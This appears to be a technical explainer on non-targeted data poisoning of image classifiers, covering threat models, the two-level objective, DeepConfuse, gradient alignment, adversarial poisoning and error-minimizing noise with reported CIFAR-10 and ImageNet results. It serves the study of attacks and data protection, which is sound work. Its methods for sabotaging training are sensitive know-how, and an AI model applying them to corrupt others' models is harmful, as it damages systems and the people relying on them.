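# Non-targeted data poisoning of image classifiers with small additive perturbations, and how it differs from backdoor poisoning

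## The attack and what the attacker is assumed to control

Data poisoning is the manipulation of training data to change how a machine-learning model behaves after training. In non-targeted poisoning, which many papers call indiscriminate or availability poisoning, the attacker wants the model to make errors on ordinary inputs in general. To attack an image classifier this way, the attacker can add a small array of numbers to the pixel values of some or all training images, leaving every label correct. A person will hardly notice the changes, but if enough images carry them, a classifier trained on those images will fit its training data and misclassify normal photographs.

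Data poisoning predates deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a system that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed. These early attacks fed made-up examples to the system. The idea of making slight changes to training examples in bulk came later. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than a hundred papers, credits it to Mei and Zhu, who worked with simple convex models, and describes how later groups extended it to deep networks.

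### How a classifier learns

An image classifier is a function that takes an image, represented as numbers, and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. CIFAR-10, a small benchmark used throughout this literature, has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, including ships, cats and frogs. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue brightness value per pixel, so it consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. People who train networks usually divide by 255, so that the values run from 0 to 1.

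A neural network, typically with millions of adjustable parameters, turns these numbers into the probabilities. Training starts from random parameters and adjusts them to reduce the loss, a measure of error. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. For a picture of a ship, the loss is about 0.1 if the network gives "ship" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gives "ship" a probability of 0.1. The training program takes a batch of, say, 128 images and computes their average loss and its gradient, a list of how fast the loss would change with each parameter. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process with the next batch. At that batch size, one pass through CIFAR-10 takes 391 steps, and a training run makes dozens of passes.

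This procedure doesn't specify which properties of a picture identify it as a ship, so gradient steps strengthen the network's response to any pixel pattern that correlates with the label, whether it is the outline of a hull or a faint texture added by an attacker.

Developers check a trained model on a test set, images that played no part in training. If accuracy on the test set is satisfactory, they usually assume that the model will do as well on other data and deploy it (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022, *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*). For example, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, trained ResNet-18, a widely used network of modest size, on the ordinary CIFAR-10 images and got 94.56% of the test images right, compared with 10% for random guessing. Such accuracy depends on training images that resemble the images the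 model is later used on, and non-targeted poisoning breaks that resemblance.

### Small changes, correct labels

The attacker takes a training image x with label y and replaces it with x + δ, still with label y. The additive perturbation δ has the same shape as the image, so for CIFAR-10 it holds 3,072 positive or negative numbers. Each image may get its own δ, or all images of a class may share one; Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, call these sample-wise and class-wise. The victim then trains a classifier on the altered data as usual. The attacker wants to minimize clean test accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the victim's model classifies correctly.

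The perturbation bound, ε, is the most that any single colour value may change. This is written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute entry of the perturbation δ. The most common setting is ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, for colour values scaled from 0 to 1. On the 0 to 255 scale, this allows a change of up to 8, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. A value of 3 can rise to 11 but can fall only to 0, the minimum.

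Each value can change only slightly, but the image has 3,072 values. If every value moves by the full 8/255, the whole perturbation has a Euclidean length of 0.0314 × √3,072, which is 1.74. Changing one colour value of one pixel from black to full brightness has a length of only 1, yet it makes an easily visible speck on a plain background. Length also understates the effect of a coordinated change. Suppose that a unit in the network adds up all 3,072 values with weights of +1 and −1. Random changes of ±8/255 would mostly cancel and would typically shift the sum by about 1.74, while changes whose signs match the weights would shift it by 3,072 × 0.0314, or about 96. Real networks are more complicated, but this is why attackers compute δ or design it carefully instead of drawing it at random. Computed perturbations also tend to reach the limit on each value. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021)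 report in *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data* that their method usually moves most pixels by the maximum.

The figure of 8/255 is a convention that Huang and colleagues take from research on adversarial examples, which are images altered at test time to fool a trained model. They treat changes of that size as imperceptible, which may overstate how hard the changes are to see. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl and colleagues also use 8/255, but they describe 4/255 as "almost imperceptible" and advise anyone who wants more discreet changes to lower ε.

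The bound limits how much the attacker may change each image, and the poison fraction is the share of training images that the attacker has altered. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a poison fraction of 1% is 500 images and 40% is 20,000. At 100%, the victim has no clean images to learn from. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) uses ε for the amount of poisoned data as a share of the training set, so an ε of 0.03 in that paper does not refer to a change in brightness.

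### The objective in two levels

Fowl and colleagues write the attacker's problem as one optimization inside another:

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \; \ell\big(f(x;\theta(\delta)),\, y\big)$$

$$\text{where} \quad \theta(\delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\, y_i\big)$$

The lower line describes ordinary training. The training set has n images xᵢ with labels yᵢ. The network f, with parameters θ, produces the output f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ) for an image altered by the perturbation δᵢ, and ℓ is the loss of that output against the correct label. The victim looks for the parameters that minimize the total loss. These are written θ(δ) because they depend on the perturbations in the data. The sign ∈ replaces an equals sign because many different parameter settings may fit the data equally well.

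In the upper line, the attacker looks for the permitted δ that gives the victim's trained model the highest average loss on clean images. 𝒟 is the distribution of clean images from which both the original training set and the test set were drawn, and 𝔼 is the average over it. The condition under "max" keeps the perturbation of every image within the bound. The formula uses loss instead of accuracy because loss changes smoothly with the model's parameters, whereas accuracy jumps each time an image goes from correctly to incorrectly classified. Since nobody can average over every possible photograph, Cinà and colleagues replace 𝒟 with a set of clean validation images in their survey's version of the formula.

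The same two lines cover partial poisoning. For every image the attacker cannot modify, δᵢ is zero, and its term in the lower sum is the ordinary training loss on a clean image. Zhe and Sakuma (2025) point out in *Beyond Full Poisoning* that the victim's training lowers the loss on these clean images, which come from the same distribution on which the attacker wants the loss to be high. They hypothesize that this partial conflict between the two levels is why straightforward extensions of older methods do poorly when clean data is present.

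A second difficulty arises whatever fraction of the training data the attacker can perturb. The perturbation δ appears only in the lower line, so the attacker can influence the loss on clean images only through a complete training run. Improving δ by a single gradient step would require differentiating through all the thousands of steps in that run. Fowl and colleagues call this intractable for neural networks, and practical attacks solve an easier problem instead.

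Lu and colleagues describe data poisoning as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower then makes the best reply. The attacker is usually the leader and the victim the follower.

### What the attacker can reach and what the attacker knows

A threat model is a list of assumptions about an attacker, including the attacker's goal. In non-targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the classifier to make errors on test images in general, and does not care which images it gets wrong or which wrong labels it assigns. For example, a ship may be classified as a frog or as a lorry.

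The attacker can alter some or all of the existing training images once, but cannot add images or change labels. Huang and colleagues assume that the owner alters the pictures when uploading them and cannot revise them afterwards or interfere with training. The attacker does nothing at test time, and the model fails on unaltered images. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey of protective uses of such perturbations, stress that the attacker is at a disadvantage after release, because the other side can compress the images, restore them or apply deliberate countermeasures while the perturbation stays fixed.

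The victim usually trains from scratch, starting from random parameters. In their survey, Cinà and colleagues also consider fine-tuning, in which the victim downloads a trained network and adapts it, and outsourcing, in which the victim has a third party do all the training. They found no non-targeted attack on image classifiers that used fine-tuning, though they see no reason in principle against one. They rule out outsourcing for attacks on accuracy, since a customer who checks the delivered model will see its poor accuracy and refuse it.

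The standard assumption is that the attacker does not know the victim's network architecture, random initial weights or training settings. The attacker therefore trains a surrogate model and computes the perturbations against it, in the hope that they transfer, that is, also damage other networks. In their shorter overview, Cinà and colleagues describe the usual method as drawing a dataset from the same distribution as the victim's data, training the surrogate on it, and attacking the surrogate. Where the victim mixes altered images with clean ones from elsewhere, Zhe and Sakuma let the data owner use extra images from the same distribution to stand in for the victim's clean ones. An owner without extra images can set aside part of the original collection.

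Papers differ in how much they assume the attacker knows about the victim's model and training. In *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data*, Fowl and colleagues run some tests in which the attacker knows the victim's architecture and optimizer but not its initialization, and others in which the attacker knows none of these. Lu and colleagues give their attacker access to both the target model and the training procedure because, they argue, attacks with access only to the training data are weak and often fail against deep networks. Accuracy figures from these different settings are not directly comparable.

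The attacker must know which classes the victim will use, because the formula contains the labels yᵢ. These classes are given for CIFAR-10, but a person who posts holiday photographs does not know whether a scraper will sort them by face, by place or by the objects in them. Zhang and colleagues list label-agnostic protection, which works without this knowledge, as a separate and later line of work.

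The remaining constraints are the size of the perturbation, the labels and the fraction of the data that is poisoned. The labels stay correct partly because the attacker may be unable to change them. NIST calls this clean-label poisoning and considers it realistic wherever the attacker does not control labelling. Its example is malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a shared platform and antivirus tools supply the label. With photographs, correct labels also help hide the attack. An annotator will still label a slightly altered ship "ship", and someone checking the dataset for mislabelled pictures will find none.

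### The saboteur and the data owner

The attacker could be a saboteur who wants someone else's classifier to fail, or a data owner who wants to publish images without letting strangers train on them. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, list the places where a saboteur could get in: open-source datasets, images scraped from the web, and outside companies that sell data. For data owners, Huang and colleagues give the example of a person who uploads a selfie. Fowl and colleagues, in their paper on proprietary data, describe a social media company that must show its users' photographs publicly but wants competitors to get no use out of them. They mention Clearview AI, which scraped photographs from social media to train facial recognition. Images that a data owner has perturbed to prevent such use are called unlearnable examples.

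When data owners poison their own data to prevent unwanted training, the usual moral roles are reversed, and papers use different terms for the two sides. Zhe and Sakuma refer to a "data owner (attacker)" and a "data exploiter (victim)", using "victim" in a technical sense that implies no sympathy. Zhang and colleagues call the owner the protector and reserve "adversary" for whoever runs the unwanted training.

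The mathematics is the same for a saboteur and for an owner who alters their own images, but the assumptions don't fit both equally well. Lu and colleagues object that changing images already in the victim's training set requires breaking into the victim's database, so they study added images instead. They acknowledge that the assumption of access suits owners better, and it does, because owners alter their files before anyone else has them. The objection is also weaker for a saboteur who alters images before the victim collects them, for instance by contributing to a public dataset. NIST notes that an adversary with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that people use to train models.

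Such a saboteur, though, would probably control only a fraction of the training set. Cinà and colleagues call needing control over a large share "a very demanding setting", because data collected in the wild comes from many people. In 2022 they considered it unclear whether attacks that need this much control could seriously harm deep networks in practice. So many experiments use a poison fraction of 100% because an owner can alter everything they release and a platform can alter everything it shows.

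Even if an attacker alters every image they release, the victim may also train on unaltered images. Fowl and colleagues acknowledge in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* that a scraper may hold copies from before the protection began or have clean pictures from another source. Huang and colleagues assume the owner can alter only part of the training data, but in their main comparisons they alter the entire training set and test smaller percentages separately. The central empirical question for both the data owner and the saboteur is therefore how much accuracy the model retains when some training images are clean, and this question is more pressing for the saboteur.

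Facial recognition is a middle case for the owner. Each person is a class, and a user who wants protection cares only about whether the model recognizes them. Fowl and colleagues tested this case by altering only the photographs of the users to be protected. The altered photographs can be a small part of the dataset yet include every photograph of a protected user, and the relevant accuracy is the model's accuracy on those users.

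NIST points out that attacks on general accuracy usually show up in standard performance measurements because the drop in accuracy is so large. This is a serious weakness for a saboteur, because a developer who sees a bad test result will not deploy the model and may look for the cause. An owner, however, loses nothing if the developer discards the images, since the purpose was to keep them out of the model. The developer needs clean test images to see the drop reliably. If the test images come from the same altered download, they carry perturbations too, and the measured accuracy may look normal.

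In other respects the owner has the harder task. The owner's pictures have to remain good enough to show, while a saboteur's only have to avoid suspicion. The owner's published photographs also have to withstand every later training run, including runs with methods that did not exist at upload, while a saboteur needs only one run to go wrong. The evidence on whether protected photographs can do this is thin. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers have tested most such protections mainly against opponents who adapt weakly or not at all, and that evidence from outside controlled benchmarks is scarce. Lu and colleagues report a harsher criticism, that unlearnable examples provide "a false sense of security".

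### What the names mean

Targeted poisoning and backdoor poisoning are related attacks that also alter the training data. Targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify one or a few chosen test images while classifying the rest normally. Backdoor poisoning makes the model give the attacker's chosen label to any input that contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, while classifying other inputs normally.

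Papers use different names for an attack on accuracy in general. Cinà and colleagues treat "indiscriminate" and "availability" as synonyms in their survey, and Zhao and colleagues add "untargeted" as a third. "Availability" comes from computer security, where an attack on availability denies legitimate users the service they expect. All three names specify the attacker's goal but not the method, so they cover flipped labels and invented images as well as small perturbations.

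Zhe and Sakuma distinguish indiscriminate attacks from availability attacks by how the data is changed. In their usage, an indiscriminate attack may add new samples or change existing ones without limit, while an availability attack makes only imperceptible changes and keeps the number of samples the same. They also list poor visual quality as a mark of indiscriminate attacks, but this isn't always true. Lu and colleagues, who use "indiscriminate" only for attacks that add points, report that their added images are visually indistinguishable from ordinary ones, although their method sets no explicit bound on the change. They call bounded changes to existing data "unlearnable examples", even though a saboteur who makes such changes isn't protecting the data. Zhang and colleagues list other names for the version used by data owners, including "unlearnable data", "availability protection" and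 "data availability attacks".

Whether an attacker adds images or alters existing ones affects both the poisoned share of the training set and the amount of clean data left. An attacker who adds 500 images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images poisons 500 out of 50,500. However many images the attacker adds, the share never reaches 100%, because the victim still has all the originals to learn from. An attacker who alters 500 images leaves only 49,500 clean ones, and could in principle alter all 50,000.

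## Perturbations computed to raise a classifier's loss

To improve δ by gradient steps, an attacker has to know how the victim's loss on clean images would change if δ changed slightly. Since δ acts only through training, the chain rule splits the answer into two parts:

$$\nabla_\delta L_{\text{clean}} = \left(\frac{\partial \theta}{\partial \delta}\right)^{\top} \nabla_\theta L_{\text{clean}}$$

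Here L_clean is the trained model's average loss on a set of clean images, and θ is its trained parameters. The gradient ∇θ L_clean takes little computation, since any training program computes gradients of that kind. The matrix ∂θ/∂δ takes much more. It describes how every trained parameter would change if a single colour value in a single training image were slightly different.

### Exact gradients for simple models

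For some models, an attacker can find this matrix without following the training run. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, did so for the support vector machine, which separates two classes with the widest possible margin. Its trained solution satisfies a known set of equations that must still hold when a training point moves slightly, so the attacker can solve them for the change in the solution. They trained the machine on 100 handwritten digits to tell two numerals apart. They then copied an image of one numeral, gave it the other's label, added it to the training set and moved it step by step in the direction that raised the loss. In the runs they show, this one image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. A 7 labelled as a 1 gradually straightened until it resembled a 1. The attack added a mislabelled image and set no small bound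 on the change, so it was much less restricted than attacks that use small perturbations and correct labels.

The same reasoning gives a formula for any model whose training has reached a minimum. If T is the training loss, its gradient with respect to θ is zero at the minimum, and differentiating that condition gives

$$\frac{\partial \theta}{\partial \delta} = -\left(\nabla^2_{\theta} T\right)^{-1} \nabla_\delta \nabla_\theta T$$

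The term ∇²θ T is a table of second derivatives with one row and one column per parameter. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, point out that for p parameters, memory use grows with p² and computing time with p³. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so its table would have about 120 trillion entries and take up about 500 terabytes. Some methods avoid storing the table, but they still require training to have reached the minimum precisely, and people usually stop training well before that.

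The alternative is to differentiate through every training step, from the last back to the first. This requires the parameters at each step. For ResNet-18 trained for 100 passes through CIFAR-10, storing them would take about 1.7 terabytes. Muñoz-González and colleagues avoided this storage by running gradient descent in reverse to recover the earlier parameters. They also stopped the simulated training early, after 60 to 200 steps in their main experiments. Each update of a poison image still requires another simulated training run and another pass back through it.

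Their attack worked on small models. By controlling 15% of the training data in a spam dataset, they raised the error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30%, and that of a network with ten hidden units to 25%. They then attacked a convolutional network with more than 450,000 parameters, adding 10 poison images to 1,000 training images of three digits. The network's error rose only slightly, while that of a logistic regression classifier under the same conditions rose from 2% to 4.3%. The poison images were only about 1% of the training set, so we can't tell from this experiment whether exact gradients would fail against deep networks if the attacker could alter all the training data. Later methods altered the whole training set and replaced the exact gradient with something that took less computation.

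### A generator trained against a simulated victim

Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019), in *Learning to Confuse*, trained a second neural network to produce the perturbations. Their method, DeepConfuse, uses an auto-encoder-like network, which compresses an image and expands it again to the original size. Here its output is a perturbation g(x) instead of a copy of the image. The last layer squeezes each value into the range from −ε to ε, so every perturbation respects the bound automatically. The generator learns by attacking a simulated victim:

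1. The program gives the simulated victim random parameters and trains it on the perturbed images x + g(x), leaving the generator unchanged. It records the victim's parameters θᵢ and the batch of images at every step.
2. It then goes back over the record. At each θᵢ it takes one trial training step on the perturbed images, using the generator as it now stands:

$$\theta' = \theta_i - \alpha \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell\big(f(x+g(x);\theta_i),\, y\big)$$

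3. It adjusts the generator to raise ℓ(f(x; θ′), y), the loss on clean images after that trial step.
4. It discards the victim and starts again with a new one, for 500 rounds in all.

The trial parameters θ′ depend on the generator through a single training step, so the program differentiates through one step instead of thousands. But each update is based only on the damage done by the next training step, not on effects later in the run. The record is kept for stability, because neither network converged when Feng and colleagues simply alternated between updating the victim and updating the generator.

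On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.032 and a small network of five convolutional layers as the victim, accuracy fell from 77.28% to 28.77%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it fell from 99.32% to 0.25%, but with a larger ε of 0.3, which allows a change of about 76 brightness steps. The altered digits also lowered the accuracy of two models that aren't neural networks, a random forest and a support vector machine. When Feng and colleagues trained the generator to make the victim mistake each digit for the next one up, 79.7% of test digits got the intended wrong label.

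The main drawback is computing time. Fowl and colleagues say such a generator takes five to seven days to train on a graphics processor, even for simple datasets.

### Steering the training gradient

Another way to avoid simulating a whole training run is to manipulate the gradients that drive it. TensorClog (Shen, Zhu and Ma, 2019) computes perturbations that make the training gradient vanish, so that the network hardly learns from the images. It mainly targeted victims who use a known, pretrained feature extractor and keep it frozen. In *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data* (March 2021), Fowl and colleagues adapted TensorClog's objective to victims who train from scratch and found a modest effect. Their own method turns the training gradient in a harmful direction instead of making it vanish.

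They adapted the idea, called gradient alignment, from a targeted attack. It starts with a reversed loss, −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. This loss is about 2.3 when p is 0.9 and about 0.1 when p is 0.1, so a network that lowers it gets worse at recognizing the image. Let u be the gradient of the reversed loss on the clean images, and let v(δ) be the gradient of the ordinary loss on the perturbed images, which is the one the victim will follow. Both are taken with respect to the network's parameters. The attacker looks for the δ that minimizes

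$$A(\delta) = 1 - \frac{\langle u,\, v(\delta)\rangle}{\|u\|\,\|v(\delta)\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so A is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they are opposed. A small training step of size η against v changes the reversed loss on clean images by about −η⟨u, v⟩. When the gradients are aligned, the reversed loss falls, so a step that improves the victim's fit to the perturbed images makes the victim worse on clean ones.

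Fowl and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on clean data and computed u from it. Starting from random perturbations, they took 240 steps to reduce A, cutting δ back to the bound after each step. They did this from eight random starts and kept the perturbations with the lowest A. The whole calculation uses only the trained network's final parameters. The victim's network starts from random parameters and passes through thousands of other settings during training, and the gradients are not guaranteed to be aligned at those settings.

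With ε = 8/255, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.16% to 36.83% when the attacker knew the victim's architecture and training settings. It fell only to 55.34% when the victim used a training procedure unfamiliar to the attacker. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, accuracy fell from 65.70% to 37.58%.

### Attacking a fixed network

Three months later, in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl and colleagues removed the victim's training from the calculation altogether. Their method, adversarial poisoning, requires one surrogate network trained on clean data, whose parameters θ* then stay fixed. For each training image, the attacker looks for the perturbation that most raises this network's loss on the correct label:

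$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \ell\big(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),\, y_i\big)$$

This is the calculation that produces an ordinary adversarial example. The usual method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeats one update:

$$\delta \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\, \ell(f(x+\delta;\theta^*),\, y)\big)\Big)$$

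The gradient shows, for each of the image's 3,072 colour values, whether an increase or a decrease would raise the loss. The sign function keeps only this direction, not the gradient's size, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same small amount α. The clip operation then limits the total change to each value to between −ε and ε. Fowl and colleagues ran 250 such steps per image. They also applied random changes such as crops during the calculation, so that the perturbation would remain effective under similar changes during the victim's training.

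A second version chooses the wrong answer in advance. A permutation g assigns every class a different class as its target, and the attacker lowers the loss on that target:

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \ell\big(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),\, g(y_i)\big)$$

The update is the same except that g(y) replaces y and α has a minus sign before it. For g, Fowl and colleagues shifted the class number by three, which in CIFAR-10's numbering pushes every cat towards "frog" and every frog towards "truck". The images keep their original labels in both versions, so the victim receives a perturbed cat labelled "cat".

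Perturbations computed with either formula raise an existing network's loss on the perturbed images, but the attacker wants a future network trained on those images to have a high loss on clean ones. Fowl and colleagues argue that the two are connected because the perturbation adds features of the wrong class, which the victim then learns under the original label. Their experiment with relabelled images supports this explanation. Otherwise, the case for using the first loss as a substitute for the second is empirical.

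With this shortcut, each image's perturbation depends only on that image and the fixed network, so a company can perturb photographs one at a time as users upload them. The attacker must first have a network trained on clean data, which Fowl and colleagues list as a limitation. The calculation is simple but slow. Each step takes about as much computation as showing the image to the network once in training, so 250 steps on every image take about as much as 250 training passes over the dataset. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, measured about 11 hours for CIFAR-10, compared with less than half an hour for the error-minimizing method of Huang and colleagues.

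### How far accuracy fell

Fowl and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10, altering all 50,000 training images with ε = 8/255. In each case, the victim was a ResNet-18 trained from random initial parameters.

| Perturbation | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 94.56% |
| Random noise | 90.52% |
| TensorClog | 84.24% |
| Gradient alignment | 53.67% |
| DeepConfuse | 31.10% |
| Adversarial poisoning (true label) | 6.25% |

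The row for random noise shows that the size of the change has little effect by itself. The noise had the full permitted strength at every colour value but lowered accuracy by only a few points. The figures for random noise and TensorClog match those in the March paper, where the clean baseline was 93.16%. Measured against that baseline, noise lowered accuracy by 2.6 points instead of 4.0, and TensorClog by 8.9 instead of 10.3, which leaves the order of the methods unchanged.

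Accuracy under adversarial poisoning is below the 10% expected from random guessing, so the network had learned something systematically wrong. A saboteur would count this as a success, but a data owner may not. Liu and colleagues prefer to measure protection by how close accuracy is to chance, because a network that scores far below chance may have learned useful features and attached them to the wrong classes.

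Fowl and colleagues computed these perturbations on a ResNet-18 and trained five architectures on the perturbed images. The table gives clean test accuracy in per cent for both versions of the attack.

| Victim | Clean data | 4/255, true label | 4/255, permuted | 8/255, true label | 8/255, permuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 92.24 | 52.97 | 28.49 | 10.98 | 7.03 |
| ResNet-18 | 94.56 | 40.14 | 23.79 | 6.25 | 7.25 |
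| GoogLeNet | 94.68 | 41.06 | 23.05 | 7.03 | 7.08 |
| DenseNet-121 | 94.90 | 42.91 | 20.90 | 7.16 | 6.22 |
| MobileNetV2 | 92.31 | 33.99 | 20.53 | 6.11 | 7.15 |

At 8/255, no architecture kept more than 11% accuracy. At the tighter bound, the permuted version worked much better than the version that only raises the loss on the true label. Even the weakest ordinary surrogate, a VGG19, brought all five victims down to between 17% and 24% accuracy. Perturbations were much less effective when computed on a surrogate that had undergone adversarial training, meaning training on inputs freshly perturbed at each step to raise its loss. These perturbations left the victims with 78% to 86% accuracy. Fowl and colleagues attribute this to such networks relying on features that small perturbations cannot easily change.

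Liu and colleagues later measured a smaller effect. They ran the permuted version with the published code and got 19.11% accuracy on a ResNet-18, or 35.90% when the victim trained without the usual random flips and crops. In the same comparison, accuracy fell to 8.94% with a successor called Self-Ensemble Protection, which computes perturbations on several snapshots of the surrogate saved during its training. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) reports 9.95% on CIFAR-10 for another recent method. Several methods therefore bring accuracy down to about the chance level when every image is altered, but the exact figure depends on how the victim trains.

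### Fixed targets for 1,000 classes

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the two versions of adversarial poisoning perform almost equally well, but on ImageNet the version with permuted labels lowers accuracy much more. Fowl and colleagues altered the entire ImageNet training set and trained a new ResNet-18 on it. Without poisoning, accuracy was 66.56%, and random guessing would give 0.1%. Raising the loss on the true label reduced accuracy to 36.63%, about the same as with gradient alignment. Using permuted labels reduced it to 1.45%, and to 3.57% even at 4/255.

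Fowl and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the number of classes that images are pushed towards. An attack that only raises the loss on the true label can push an image towards any wrong class, and they found that it can push most images towards a relatively small number of classes. If it pushed the 1,000 ImageNet classes towards 50 targets, with 20 classes going to each, the features of one target, such as an ostrich, would appear in training images with 20 different labels. A network relying on those features alone would be right about one time in 20, so training would do little to make it use them. A permutation gives each class its own target, so the added features identify the label exactly.

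This remains a hypothesis, but it fits the uneven results of the true-label version. Some sets of perturbations did much less damage than others, apparently because the random starting point affects which wrong class each image moves towards. The true-label figures that Fowl and colleagues report, including the 6.25%, come from one of their better sets. An owner with the clean data can also choose among sets, but the permuted version is safer.

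A fixed shift of three does not account for which classes look alike. *Trainwreck* (Zahálka, 2023) presents an attack designed for sabotage that does. It uses a pretrained network to estimate which classes resemble each other, then runs PGD on a surrogate to push the images of one class towards a similar one. All images in a class share one perturbation, which stays within 8/255. Zahálka reports damage to several large architectures, including a fine-tuned vision transformer. A year earlier, Cinà and colleagues had found no non-targeted attack on fine-tuned image classifiers.

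### Twenty steps and 250 steps

A few months before adversarial poisoning appeared, Huang and colleagues tested much the same idea. They computed error-maximizing perturbations on a pretrained ResNet-18, with the same bound of 8/255, and added them to all of CIFAR-10. When each image had its own perturbation, the victim still learned to classify clean images. The noise interfered with learning only when all images of a class shared one perturbation, and even then accuracy peaked at 50% during training. They concluded that error-maximizing noise computed separately for each image could not protect data.

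The main known difference between the two experiments is that Huang and colleagues ran 20 PGD steps and Fowl and colleagues ran 250. When Fowl and colleagues varied the number of steps, a ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned images reached 16.53% accuracy with 50 steps, 9.87% with 100 and 6.25% with 250. An older single-step attack left it at 76.35%. Both findings can therefore be right, because the negative result applies to a weak version of the attack. Liu and colleagues gave the same explanation in 2026. The experiments also differed in other details, such as the random crops used in computing the perturbations, so comparing them does not perfectly isolate the effect of the number of steps.

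Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) looked at the question more closely in *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, using the permuted version. They recorded the victim's accuracy at the end of training and its highest accuracy across 100 passes.

| PGD steps | Final accuracy | Peak accuracy | Perturbed images that fool other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61.84% | 83.43% | 17.34% |
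| 100 | 11.59% | 45.02% | 80.26% |
| 250 | 8.15% | 57.30% | 91.70% |

The last column is an average over four architectures trained on clean data. Ten steps are evidently too few, since most of the perturbed images don't fool other networks and the victim learns a good deal. This helps explain the result of Huang and colleagues at 20 steps, although their attack isn't directly comparable because it raised the loss on the true label. Going from 100 to 250 steps lowers the final accuracy a little but raises the peak accuracy by 12 points. The peak at 250 steps came after only eight passes, so a victim who kept the model that did best on clean images would end up with 57.3% accuracy instead of 8.15%.

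Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that perturbations that fool other networks well do not, in general, poison well, though the table might suggest otherwise. They built an attack that combines PGD with recolouring and slight spatial distortion, and is not confined to the 8/255 bound. Its images fooled the four networks 91.13% of the time, almost exactly as often as those from 250 steps of plain PGD, yet a victim trained on them still scored 80.00%. Random noise shared by all images of a class fooled the networks only 12.14% of the time, but a victim trained on those images scored 11.64%.

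## Perturbations that lower the loss, and patterns made without a trained model

Perturbations can spoil training without fooling an existing network. Huang and colleagues computed perturbations that lower a network's loss on the correct label, the opposite of adversarial poisoning, and called them error-minimizing noise.

Training updates a network using the derivatives of the loss. If the network gives the correct label a probability of p, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to its score for that label is −(1 − p). When the network gives the label "ship" a probability of 0.1 for a picture of a ship, the size of this derivative is 0.9. If a perturbation raises the probability to 0.999, the size falls to 0.001. The picture then has far less influence on the next training step, and the network learns little from it about what ships look like.

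### The min-min objective

The attacker looks for surrogate parameters θ and perturbations δ that together make the loss as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \ell\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

Adversarial training has the same form, except that the inner "min" is a "max". In the attacker's original two-level problem, the victim lowered one loss and the attacker raised another. Here, both levels lower the same loss, so a program can alternate between updating θ and δ. Experiments have found that the victim does badly on clean images, but the formula doesn't guarantee this because it doesn't include the loss on those images.

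For CIFAR-10, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start a surrogate ResNet-18 with random parameters.
2. Train the surrogate for M = 10 steps on the perturbed images x + δ.
3. Hold the surrogate fixed. For every image, take T = 20 signed-gradient steps as in PGD, but with a minus sign before α so that the loss falls, and clip δ to the bound after each step.
4. Measure the surrogate's error rate on the perturbed images. Stop if it is below 1%; otherwise, go back to step 2.

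Huang and colleagues set the step size α to a tenth of ε, or 0.8 brightness levels when ε = 8/255. Twenty steps of this size can move a colour value from one end of its permitted range to the other.

The surrogate trains for only ten steps per turn, about a fortieth of one pass through CIFAR-10 at a batch size of 128. Huang and colleagues say that its training has to be limited for the noise to be effective. This is probably because a surrogate trained for longer would lower the loss by learning the real content of the photographs, leaving less loss for the perturbations to remove.

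### One perturbation per image or one per class

The steps above produce sample-wise noise, with a separate δ for each of the 50,000 images. Class-wise noise uses only ten perturbations, one for each class. The program goes through the images of a class and takes one step per image on their shared δ, so that the pattern doesn't fit any single image too closely. Huang and colleagues computed these patterns from a fifth of the training images, stopped when the error rate fell below 10%, and then added the patterns to the whole training set.

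Generating class-wise noise took about 10% of the time of a normal training run, compared with 60% for sample-wise noise. An owner can also add a stored class pattern to a new photograph without further computation.

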